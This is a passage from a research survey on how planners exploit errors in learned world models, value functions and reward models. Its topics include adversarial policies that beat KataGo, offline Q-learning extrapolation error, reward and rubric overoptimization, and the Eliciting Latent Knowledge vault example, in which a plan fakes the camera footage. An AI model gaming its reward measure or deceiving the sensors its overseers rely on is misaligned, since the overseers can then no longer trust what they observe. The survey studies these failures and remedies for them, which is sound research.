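Their second remedy, *adversarial fine-tuning*, works without a simulator. For each recorded step, it finds the small change to the state and action that would most increase the model's prediction error. It then trains the model to predict the recorded next state from the changed input. On six simulated tasks and one task with real recordings of human movement, a gradient search after this training matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time.

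Agrawal and colleagues think the benefit comes from a smoother cost. On PushT, they plotted how the predicted cost changes with the actions. Adversarial fine-tuning produced a broad valley around the best plan, while training on the planner's own mistakes barely changed the shape. A gradient search on a rough surface can get stuck in a dip that exists only in the model, and smoothing removes many such dips. Smoothing wouldn't necessarily correct a broad error like the one on Wall, where the labels were wrong.

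### Staying close to familiar plans

A planner can also avoid plans for which its world model has too little data. Boney and colleagues did this with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from recorded sequences of states and actions. Its error is larger on sequences unlike those in its training data, so the researchers subtracted that error from each plan's score.

With this penalty, the reactor plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the plant's hand-designed controllers. For the simulated runner, the cross-entropy method's average return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, although returns varied by around 3,000. The gradient search, which had failed completely before the penalty was added, reached a return of 12,796.

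However, a planner that avoids unfamiliar plans also collects less new data. When Boney and colleagues penalized unfamiliar plans throughout training, the runner learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten attempts. A planner without the penalty eventually did better.

*Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the benefits and harms of searching near familiar actions. A large pretrained network controlled a robot arm. When a monitor detected that the arm had stopped making progress, a planner used a learned world model to search for a short correction, then returned control to the network. The search started from the network's proposed action and varied it only in ways that were common in recorded data.

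Over 3,000 simulated trials, this raised success from 72.6% to 81.5%. The planner rescued 369 attempts that would otherwise have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded. In some of the ruined attempts, the world model predicted successful grasps of a thin wine bottle that didn't happen, and the arm sometimes knocked the bottle over. Crosby and colleagues write that staying near recorded actions reduces this kind of exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. They also attribute some losses to the monitor, which sometimes stepped in when nothing was wrong, so prediction errors don't account for all 102.

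### Learning from what really happened

Each time a robot acts, it finds out whether its last prediction was right. Replanning makes only limited use of this information because the world model stays the same. On Wall, the benchmark's usual procedure replans and also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and 88% of attempts succeeded by the second plan. On Cube, replanning raised success only from 64% to 70%. Replanning also can't undo mistakes such as tipping a bottle or exceeding a reactor's pressure limit.

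A planner can also correct the world model as it acts. In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied AdaJEPA, a method that updates the model after every few actions and restores the original at the end of each attempt. On a simulated object-pushing task, it raised the success rate from 48.7% to 78.0% with a shape the model had seen in training, and from 24.7% to 52.0% with a new one.

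To find out what AdaJEPA's updates corrected, Niu and colleagues reset the simulator to the same state many times and tried nine blocks of actions from it. A large part of the model's error was an offset that was the same for every action. Adding only the correction of this offset to the original model recovered 91% of the improvement.

A constant error in the predicted state can change the ranking of plans, unlike an error that lowers every score equally. The score is the distance from the predicted state to the goal. If every prediction is 10 centimeters too far to the right, a plan that seems to end exactly on the goal really ends 10 centimeters to its left, yet it ranks above a plan that really reaches the goal.

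These corrections don't always last. When Niu and colleagues estimated the offset during each attempt and subtracted it, success was 72.0% for the familiar shape and 40.7% for the new one. When they used the offset from the previous attempt instead, success fell to 45.3% and 16.0%, worse than with no correction. They got the best results, 86.7% and 77.3%, by combining temporary corrections with a second set of updates learned slowly over 100 earlier attempts.

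### When the search is too weak

A plan can fail because the search exploited an error in the world model, or because the search missed a better plan that the model would have rated correctly. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls a failure a *search error* if another planner could have avoided it with the same world model, cost function and amount of computing, and a *model error* if no such planner could.

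In PushT, the standard cross-entropy search rarely tries a long push in one direction because it draws each action independently. The world models take actions in blocks of five, and independently drawn actions within a block tend to cancel out. If each has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or about 0.45. In the training data, where neighboring actions are very similar, the standard deviation of the average is 0.89.

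Yin and colleagues changed the search so that it draws one action per block and repeats it five times. With the same world models and number of candidates, the success rate rose for all three models on all three tasks. Total failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts, so search errors caused at least 55% of the original failures. On Wall with DINO-WM, failures fell from 13 to 2 in 150 attempts.

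Some of the 55% of failures may still involve exploitation, because a plan that exploits the world model also counts as a search error if another planner could have avoided it. The evidence for weak search comes from 24 PushT problems with JEPA-WM, where the standard search never left the range of the training data. The improved search found plans with a lower median predicted cost (0.075 instead of 0.089), and their real cost was also lower (0.081 instead of 0.147).

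Repeating actions had mixed results with another planner, NG, which returns the single candidate with the best score, whereas the cross-entropy method returns the average of its best candidates. With repeated actions, NG solved more problems on Wall and PointMaze, but on PushT its successes fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. On the 24 problems that Yin and colleagues examined, 35.4% of the movements in NG's plans were outside the training range, compared with 0.7% for the cross-entropy method. The median predicted cost of NG's plans was 0.132, while the real cost was 0.535. Averaging many good candidates seems to cancel some of their individual errors, while picking the top one keeps the error that improved its score.

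These results also explain why DINO-WM scores 91% on Wall in Yin and colleagues' tests of the standard planner but 39% in Tian and colleagues' study. The standard benchmark uses short searches and allows up to three plans per attempt. For DINO-WM and a related model on Wall and PointMaze, the standard planner had failed 179 of 600 attempts after its first plan but only 33 after its third. Reporting only the final result can therefore hide how often a single plan fails.

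### Training language agents on predicted outcomes

Prediction errors can also affect systems that use a world model only for training. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write programs for machine-learning competitions. Normally, each program must run before the model gets a reward, which takes a lot of computer time. They replaced these runs with a second copy of the language model, which read each program, predicted the result of running it, and reported a score.

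Scores on 14 competitions held out from training, as average percentiles on the original leaderboards, were:

| Training | Smaller agent (4 billion parameters) | Larger agent (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Predicted outcomes only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Mostly predicted, about 10% real, no corrections | 13.5 | 16.8 |
| The same mixture with two corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 |

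Agents trained only on predictions got most of the benefit of real runs with less than a third of the computing. They still scored 2.3 and 2.7 points lower than agents trained on real runs, and the ranking was the same on a second benchmark of 60 tasks.

Yang and colleagues divide the predictor's error into random noise and bias, which remains after averaging repeated predictions. They prove an upper limit on how far training can end up from the best possible result. The noise adds a term to this limit that shrinks with smaller training steps, but the bias adds one that neither smaller steps nor longer training removes. The bias term limits what the proof can guarantee, but the proof doesn't show that every biased predictor must hold an agent back.

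The predictor's bias affects training only when it favors some attempts over others. The training method compares eight attempts at the same task and rewards those that score above the group's average, so overrating all eight by the same amount has no effect. But if the predictor overrates only the programs that look sophisticated, the agent learns to write more of them, whether or not they work.

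The two corrections use the programs that Yang and colleagues did run. The first fits a curve from predicted to real scores and updates it as training goes on. The second gives real runs more weight when the predictions are less accurate. With both, the agents did better than those trained on real runs alone and needed about a third of the computing.

The lower scores from uncorrected predictions don't prove that the agents learned to exploit the predictor, since vague predictions would also slow learning. The first correction can't reverse the order of two programs, because its curve never slopes downward. If the predictor rates a broken program above a working one, only a real run can reveal the error.

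## How do value errors get exploited when outcomes are predicted first?

The game of Go isolates value errors because its rules determine exactly what each move does to the board. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, has these rules built in. By playing against itself, it learned which moves are worth considering and how likely each position is to lead to a win. It chooses each move with a tree search, which follows possible continuations using the rules and the learned estimates. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

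Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program called the *adversary* to beat KataGo. The adversary started with random moves and learned only from games against frozen copies of KataGo. These were first early, weak versions, then the latest version, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

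The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the training, with about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own training took, and got a different attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

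| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary loses to amateurs, so its wins don't come from being good at Go. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone.

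More search helped KataGo but made plans worse on the Wall task. KataGo searches with the real rules of Go, so when a line of play reaches the capture of the ring, the actual result replaces the network's mistaken estimate. The search on Wall could use only the predictions of the faulty world model.

The two cases also differ in what finds the error. KataGo does choose moves because their scores are wrongly high, but an outside opponent, rather than KataGo's own search, found the weakness over many games and then steered play toward the rings. Self-play had probably left the error in place because neither side could exploit it.

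A program's strength against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable it is. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar result in the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced an opponent trained to beat it, although the study trained only one such opponent per agent.

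### Why defenses for KataGo keep failing

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

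Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant points directly. They then trained a new attack against each defended program:

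| Defended program | Visits | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks capture rings of different sizes and shapes. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but a program that has learned to handle one kind of ring can still misjudge another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits.

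The defenses did make attacks harder, especially when combined with search. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits. Another attack on the nine-round program won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack is easy, but a newly trained one can still succeed.

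Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They mixed the two types of network and compared the hybrid with a standard network trained on the same human games. Each played the original ring-capturing adversary 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The standard network lost 70% of these games and the hybrid lost 24%. The hybrid evaluates rings more accurately, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a new adversary against it, a test that the earlier defenses failed.

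### How a planner keeps its own values too high

Value errors can also persist without an opponent looking for them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studied programs that learn from their own searches in Connect Four and Chomp, where the researchers could check moves against perfect play. The programs were given the rules and became strong, but they didn't reliably find the perfect moves. The paper points out that a wrong value affects the search, which produces the games from which the next values are learned.

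The robot-control method TD-MPC2 has a version of this problem. Its planner controls the robot by searching for a good action sequence. A separate policy network suggests some of the candidate sequences and supplies the action for the last predicted state, where the Q-function estimates all later rewards. The Q-function is trained to estimate the rewards the policy would get, but nearly all of its training data come from the planner's actions.

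Training can spread a value error from one state to the state before it. Suppose the planner takes an action, earns 1 point and reaches a new state. There, the policy would choose an action that the Q-function rates at 30 points but that is really worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the training target for the planner's action is 1 + 0.9 × 30 = 28, when it should be 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The error of 20 in the new state has made the target for the previous state 18 points too high.

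If the robot tried the overrated action, the poor result would correct the estimate. But the planner may choose a better action, and then the overrated action's true result never enters the data. Training also pushes the policy toward whatever the Q-function rates highest, including actions it overrates.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the delay with a small map in which one of two end points is overrated. When a planner that looks one step ahead starts on the left, it detects a reward of 10 and collects it every time, so it never corrects the other end point's value. When the planner starts on the right, it heads for the overrated end point. A program that simply followed its values would have gone there at once and corrected the error.

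Lin and colleagues measured the errors in TD-MPC2 by comparing its value estimates with the average return from 100 episodes in which the policy acted alone. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping robot with 4 control inputs and 231% too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 inputs, they were 746% too high on a sliding task and 2,159% too high on a running task, or more than 22 times the true value.

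Their remedy, TD-M(PC)², changes how the policy learns. TD-MPC2 trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values, plus a bonus for variety. TD-M(PC)² adds a term that favors actions the planner was likely to take in the same state:

policy's objective = average of [Q(s, a) − α · log π(a|s) + β · log μ(a|s)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, μ(a|s) is the probability that the planner chose that action in that state when it collected the data, and α and β set the strength of the two extra terms. The policy now mostly proposes actions for which real results exist, so the Q-function has to extrapolate less often. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and doesn't modify the planner.

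The value estimates moved much closer to the real returns on all four tasks. On a set of humanoid movement tasks, the average score after two million steps was more than double that of TD-MPC2. On seven somewhat easier tasks, the average gain was small. Lin and colleagues also tried a version whose policy only imitated the planner. It did almost as well on the two tasks where they tested it, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from avoiding untested actions.

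These comparisons measure error against the policy's return, but the planner controls the robot. *DPMPC* splits the error into the gap between the estimate and the policy's value and the gap between the policy's value and the planner's. Suppose the policy is worth 10 points, the planner is worth 14, and the estimate is 13. The estimate is 3 points too high for the policy, but the policy is worth 4 points less than the planner, so the estimate is 1 point too low for what the robot will earn. A large overestimate by Lin and colleagues' measure could therefore be a smaller one, or none, for the planner.

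*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the value error against the planner's own return and still found overestimates. When a planner chose the actions for MR.Q, a method that normally acts through its learned policy, the values became too high in nearly every environment. Planning improved performance only in Ant, a four-legged walking task, where the overestimate was smallest. TD-MPC2's values were less inflated, but still too high on several tasks.

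Value functions can also underestimate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) used TD-MPC2's Q-functions to evaluate a stronger policy's actions on a dog-running task. Q-functions trained without the planner gave values that were far too low and nearly the same for every episode. Those trained with the planner also gave values that were too low, but the errors were much smaller, probably because the planner's random sampling had led the agent to try more good actions. So planning can create overestimates, but it can also supply the data that correct underestimates. An underestimate can make the planner reject a good plan, but it can't make a bad plan look better than it is.

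The stronger policy came from *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), which trains the policy to imitate the planner. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) argues that tying a policy to actions the planner took long ago, as earlier remedies do, may slow learning because the planner has since improved. It instead searches again from old states, penalizing plans with uncertain return estimates, and trains the policy on the results. *Beyond Policy Alignment* keeps TD-M(PC)²'s constraint but also changes the Q-function's training targets and the value the planner adds at the end of its predictions.

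### When the world model imagines an impossible state

Every Go position and every state of a simulated robot has a true value, even if nobody knows it. But a flawed world model can predict states that could never occur, and these states may have no true value to learn.

*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) demonstrates this with a simple video game called Shooter. A spaceship fires bullets at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, and a hit earns 10 points, or 20 if the bullet strikes the middle of the target. The screen shows a different explosion for each kind of hit. A natural reward function checks the screen for these explosions, and it gives the correct reward for every screen the real game can produce.

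The world model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch of pixels around it. For some pixels of an explosion, the patch is too small to include the bullet that caused it, so the model draws the explosion wrong. The reward function doesn't detect the garbled explosion and gives no reward. The planner then calculates that firing loses a point and gains nothing, even when the bullet would hit.

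The same kind of fault can make a bad plan look good. Suppose the delivery robot carries one parcel, and its world model has a flaw: when the robot drives past the house without stopping, the model predicts that the parcel is on the doorstep *and* still in the robot's tray. Its designers might have written either of two rules:

- Rule A gives 20 points if the parcel is on the doorstep.
- Rule B gives 20 points if the parcel is on the doorstep and the tray is empty.

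In the real world, the two rules always agree, because a parcel can't be in two places. If driving past takes 4 minutes, Rule A scores the plan at 20 − 4 = 16, which is higher than the park's 14. Rule B scores it at −4, which is the plan's true value.

The designers could not have learned which rule to use from any record of real deliveries. The usual division into prediction error and value error doesn't show which rule is right either, because the result depends on the rule used to measure it. With Rule A, the prediction error is 20 and the value error is 0, while with Rule B the same wrong prediction produces an error of 0. The prediction error can't be measured in true value either, because a parcel in two places has no true value. The failure comes from combining this world model with this rule, and changing either one could fix it.

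Rule B isn't safer in general. If the model also predicted that the parcel stays in the tray after a proper delivery, Rule B would give no points for delivering anything, much like the reward function in Shooter.

Talvitie's remedy is to train the reward function on imagined states. The world model and the real game start from the same state and run side by side with the same actions. At each step, the reward function learns to predict the *real* reward from the *imagined* state. A garbled explosion then earns 20 points if the real game gave 20 points at that moment, and the robot's two-place parcel earns nothing if the robot delivered nothing on the real trip.

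He calls the remaining mismatch the *hallucinated reward error*:

sum over steps t of γ^(t−1) · average |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

Here sₜ is the real state at step t, zₜ is the imagined one, R is the true reward, and R̂ is the learned reward function. The error can be small even if the imagined states are wrong, as long as the predicted rewards are accurate. Talvitie proves that this error limits the average error in predicted action values, provided the world is deterministic and later actions don't depend on what happens along the way.

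He tested the idea in Shooter with three reward functions: the hand-written perfect one, one learned from real screens, and one learned from imagined screens. With the small-patch world model, planning with the perfect reward function failed. The function learned from real screens did somewhat better because it happened to give sensible rewards for some garbled screens. The one learned from imagined screens did about as well as planning with a perfect world model. This last result required a world model that had also been trained on its own imagined states, since otherwise errors accumulated until the screens were useless.

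The remedy gives up some of the advantage of separate parts, because a reward function fitted to one world model's mistakes may be wrong for another, so engineers can't freely swap models. The reward function also can't distinguish outcomes for which the model predicts the same state. If the robot's model predicts a parcel in two places for both real deliveries and drive-bys, and the two are equally common in training, the learned reward for that state will be about 10 points, which is wrong for both.

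Later work tries to catch impossible states instead. *MEND* (2026) calls a predicted state hallucinated if the action could not have led to it from the current state. It trains a detector to flag such predictions, then moves the suspicious parts of the predicted state toward valid ones or saves the case for retraining the world model. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a component that rejects unreachable goals before a planner pursues them, which reduced misguided plans and improved performance. A check of the predicted state alone would flag the state with the parcel in two places. It could miss errors like those on Wall, where the predicted scenes looked ordinary but the actions didn't lead to them.

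Training on imagined states also requires a source of real reward. A video game provides a score automatically, but in many tasks people have to judge the outcome, often from camera images.

### Plans that fool the camera

Planners such as V-JEPA 2 compare a predicted camera view with a picture of the goal. If a plan makes the camera show the goal without achieving it, a perfect world model will correctly predict the misleading view, and the plan will get a high score.

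*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a thought experiment in which an AI system controls a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has so many locks, doors and other devices that no person can follow what a complicated plan does. A world model predicts what the cameras will show after each plan, people or a model of their judgment rate the predicted footage, and a search picks the plan with the best rating. One possible plan keeps thieves out, while another lets the diamond disappear but puts a picture of it in front of the camera.

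Suppose a safe diamond is worth 100 points, and in past recordings the diamond was really there in 99% of the cases where the footage showed it. A function that rates only footage can do no better on those recordings than give such footage 99 points. If real protection costs 5 points and the fake picture costs 1, the planner compares:

| Plan | Value of predicted footage | Cost | Score | True worth |
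|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the diamond | 99 | 5 | 94 | 95 |
| Show a fake picture | 99 | 1 | 98 | −1 |

The rating was accurate on average for past footage. It fails here because the search can select the rare case in which the picture is misleading, and that case takes fewer resources.

Replacing the world model with the real vault and real cameras would not change the footage or either score, so a substitution test would not reveal a fault in the world model. Better training of the values wouldn't help either if their only input is the footage, because the two plans produce identical images and any function of the images must give them the same score. More cameras would make faking harder, but the problem remains if a plan can fake the footage from all of them.

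### Rating hidden states instead of images

The world model may contain the missing information. To predict the footage correctly, it may have to represent the picture in front of the camera, and perhaps also where the diamond went. Engineers could apply the values to this internal state instead of the images. But the state might be a list of thousands of numbers with no entry labeled "diamond," so they would first have to find out which patterns in the numbers mean that the diamond is safe.

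Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider training a *reporter*, a network that reads the world model's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train it on cases where they know the answer. They hope the reporter will learn to translate the world model's information about the diamond into answers, but it could instead learn to predict what a person watching the footage would believe and give that as its answer.

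Both kinds of reporter give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so the training examples can't distinguish them. Their answers differ when the footage misleads people, and a planner searching for high scores may find just those cases. The robot's two rules had the same weakness, because they gave the same results on everything the designers could check and different results for a state that only the world model produced. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider many ways to favor the translating reporter, such as penalizing complexity, and for each they describe a case where it could fail.

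John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why a translation is necessary. He argues that people's values are about things in their own models of the world that they can't observe directly. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied by a convincing fake smile. The friend's happiness is a *latent variable*, meaning that it has to be inferred from observations. To give such values to an AI system, its designers must point to whatever in the system's world model corresponds to the person's latent variable.

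The world model may have no exact match for the concepts people use, because it learns whatever helps it predict its data. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect copy. The owner would say that the diamond is gone. But if the swap never affects the footage, a world model trained only to predict footage need not learn to distinguish the two stones, and in that case no reporter could recover the difference from its internal state.

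The mismatch can also come from people's own vague and mistaken concepts, because a more accurate world model may have nothing that corresponds to them. Designers would then have to decide what a person would want if they learned that their concept was wrong, and better predictions would not remove the need for that decision.

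## What happens when plans are scored without predicting their outcomes?

In the vault example, engineers could at least compare the predicted footage with what the cameras later showed. A direct scorer makes no such prediction. It is trained on examples of situations and plans, each labeled with a number, until its outputs match those numbers. The numbers may be rewards a robot actually earned, estimates of future reward, or people's ratings.

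The second delivery robot's score for the park was 3 points too high, but it contained no forecast that engineers could check. A direct score combines an estimate of what will happen with a judgment of what that is worth, so engineers can't tell from the score alone which one is wrong. If the training numbers were ratings, the engineers may also have no measured total to check the score against. They can compare it with more ratings, but those may contain the same mistake.

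### How a Q-function overrates actions that nobody tried

Engineers often train a Q-function on a fixed set of records, because trial and error with real equipment can be expensive or dangerous. This is called *offline* reinforcement learning. Each record contains a state s, an action a, the reward r, and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

target = r + γ · (highest Q-value of any action in s′)

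The records supply r and s′, but the last term comes from the Q-function itself. The action with the highest Q-value in s′ may be one nobody tried there.

Suppose people steered a delivery robot on all its recorded trips. At one junction they turned left, which is worth 12 points, or right, which is worth 10. Nobody took the stairs, where the robot would fall and lose 5 points. With γ = 1, the error arises and then spreads from state to state, as it can in TD-MPC2:

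1. The network has to give the stairs some value. It extrapolates from the recorded turns and arrives at 17.
2. In one record, the robot drives from the depot to the junction and loses 2 points. The target should be −2 + 12 = 10, but the formula uses the value of the stairs, so the target is −2 + 17 = 15.
3. In another record, the robot drives from its charging bay to the depot and loses 1 point. The target is now −1 + 15 = 14 instead of 9.
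4. No record includes the stairs, so no target corrects the 17. When training raises the values of recorded actions, the value of the stairs can rise with them, and the next round of targets is higher still.

When the robot acts on these values, it takes the stairs. The formula passes on only overestimates. If the network had output 5 instead of 17, the formula would have used the left turn, and the error would have done no harm.

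This is the optimizer's curse, repeated at every step. If every state offers ten equally good actions with separate errors of about 1 point, the average overestimate of 1.54 points worked out earlier recurs at each step. At γ = 0.9, the total levels off at 0.9 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.9), or about 14 points.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the underlying fault *extrapolation error*. In one experiment, they trained two programs simultaneously, with the same algorithm and records, to control a simulated hopping robot. The first program controlled the robot and produced the records, while the second only learned from them. The second did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the first program's stayed stable. Unlike the first program, the second could not try an action it overrated and see the poor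 result.

Even a program that learned from a million steps of expert control soon scored actions the expert hadn't taken higher than the expert's own, and it failed to learn the task.

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, BCQ, limits the choice of actions. A separate network generates actions similar to those in the records, and the program picks the one with the highest Q-value after small adjustments. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed the Q-values instead. Their method, CQL, adds a penalty to the training error:

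α · (average Q-value of the actions the policy favors − average Q-value of the recorded actions)

At the junction, this penalty lowers the value of the stairs and raises the values of the two turns. Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the policy's estimated value very likely doesn't exceed its true value. The guarantee applies to the average over the policy's actions, so Q can still be too high for a single action. CQL often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods.

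### Where offline Q-learning still fails

A learned Q-function can strongly favor untried actions. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the actions in standard datasets with those a learned Q-function rated highest. The recorded actions averaged about 60% to 80% of the maximum size, while the top-rated actions were almost always at the limit of the allowed range, where no data constrained the Q-function. When an action has many components, such as one command per joint, a Q-value that keeps rising along just one of them can be enough to cause a bad choice.

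In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They used up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount, on four hard simulated robot tasks, and made sure that the records covered the actions needed to solve them. None of the four standard methods could solve all four tasks, and all four methods failed completely on the hardest, which involves moving eight cubes. Using networks up to 35 times larger wasn't enough either.

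Park and colleagues blame the number of steps over which errors can build up. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, a row of states in which one of two actions moves the program one state forward and the other sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning, which builds each target from the estimate one step later, with a version that adds up 64 real rewards before it uses an estimate. In a lock with 4,096 states, the ordinary version passes information back through about 4,096 estimates and the other through about 64.

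Both versions matched their own training targets about equally well, but the ordinary version's Q-values were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. The training error didn't reveal this, because each estimate was consistent with the next one even as the errors accumulated. The records covered every action, so untried actions can't explain the failure.

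Using more real rewards per target also helped on many of the robot tasks. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, combines this with a policy that first picks an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but it didn't master them all.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) checks the estimates against recorded sequences. Choosing the best actions from the start can't be worse, on average, than following the recorded actions for a few steps and choosing the best ones after that. If the Q-values imply otherwise, the earlier value is too low or the later one is too high, and training penalizes the mismatch. The method did better than one-step and multi-step Q-learning on a range of benchmarks. The check uses real rewards, but engineers can't tell from it whether the program misjudged what would happen or how good it would be.

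### Learned reward models

Reward models, which score a language model's responses and any plans they contain, usually learn from people who saw two responses and chose the better one. A standard formula links the scores to those choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A leads by 1 point, 73% of people should prefer it, and if it leads by 3 points, 95% should. Adding 100 to every score would not change these percentages. A score of 7 therefore predicts nothing observable on its own, and comparing it with another score predicts only which response people will prefer.

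Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how true quality falls when a program optimizes such a score too far, which they called *overoptimization*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the formula that they fitted to reinforcement learning:

gain in true score = d · (α − β · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's responses from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and training data. By this formula, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Training beyond that point leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

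The same 2024 study looked at methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It measured true quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses. Quality again rose and then fell, and the formula still fitted well. Correcting for the tendency to reward long responses didn't prevent the decline.

More training data for the reward model lets a program optimize further, but the returns are small. Aouad and colleagues found that the best true score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root by only 40%. The pattern also held when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. In their theory, ten times as much data justifies choosing from at most about ten times as many responses.

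Models can also overoptimize a *rubric*, a checklist of criteria for judging a response, even though people can see what earns points. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved until about step 240, when its true score on a separate test reached 31.2%. The true score then fell, while the score it was optimizing kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

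Another option is to combine several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review of training methods, this reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it. Language models that act as judges tend to favor long answers and their own work, and judges from different model families share some errors. The review also notes that learning tends to slow when a checker regularly rejects good answers, and can stall or collapse when the checker predictably accepts bad ones.

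### Can people recognize a good plan?

Paul Christiano's essay *Approval-directed agents* (2014) describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after careful thought, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer may think about consequences, but the agent doesn't have to predict them. A benefit that the overseer can't foresee doesn't raise an action's rating, so the agent has less reason to adopt strategies that people don't understand.

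The design needs overseers who can recognize a good action before seeing its results. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, with 126 users and 300 math and trivia questions. Language models wrote two step-by-step plans for each question, and users chose the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly. They then received one of the two plans at random and had three minutes to follow it, using a calculator or a web search.

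This produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. Balepur and colleagues combined accuracy and speed into one measure of helpfulness, adjusted for differences in users' skill. They then checked how often various methods picked the more helpful plan of each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method of choosing | Math | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
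| GPT-4o's judgment | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Six reward models | 51.3% to 60.0% | 50.7% to 53.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

In 129 of the 300 pairs, most users preferred the less helpful plan. Users also couldn't tell which plans would help them personally, since they did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected. Even testing the plans with an agent didn't reliably predict which ones would help a person.

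Everyone in this study wanted a quick and correct answer, so the users' mistakes were in judging what the plans would lead to. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, users preferred a plan that told them to find his "biggest box office hit" to one that asked for his "major films." But some people typed "biggest box office hit" into the search tool and landed on an irrelevant page. The preferred plan led to the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the other plan.

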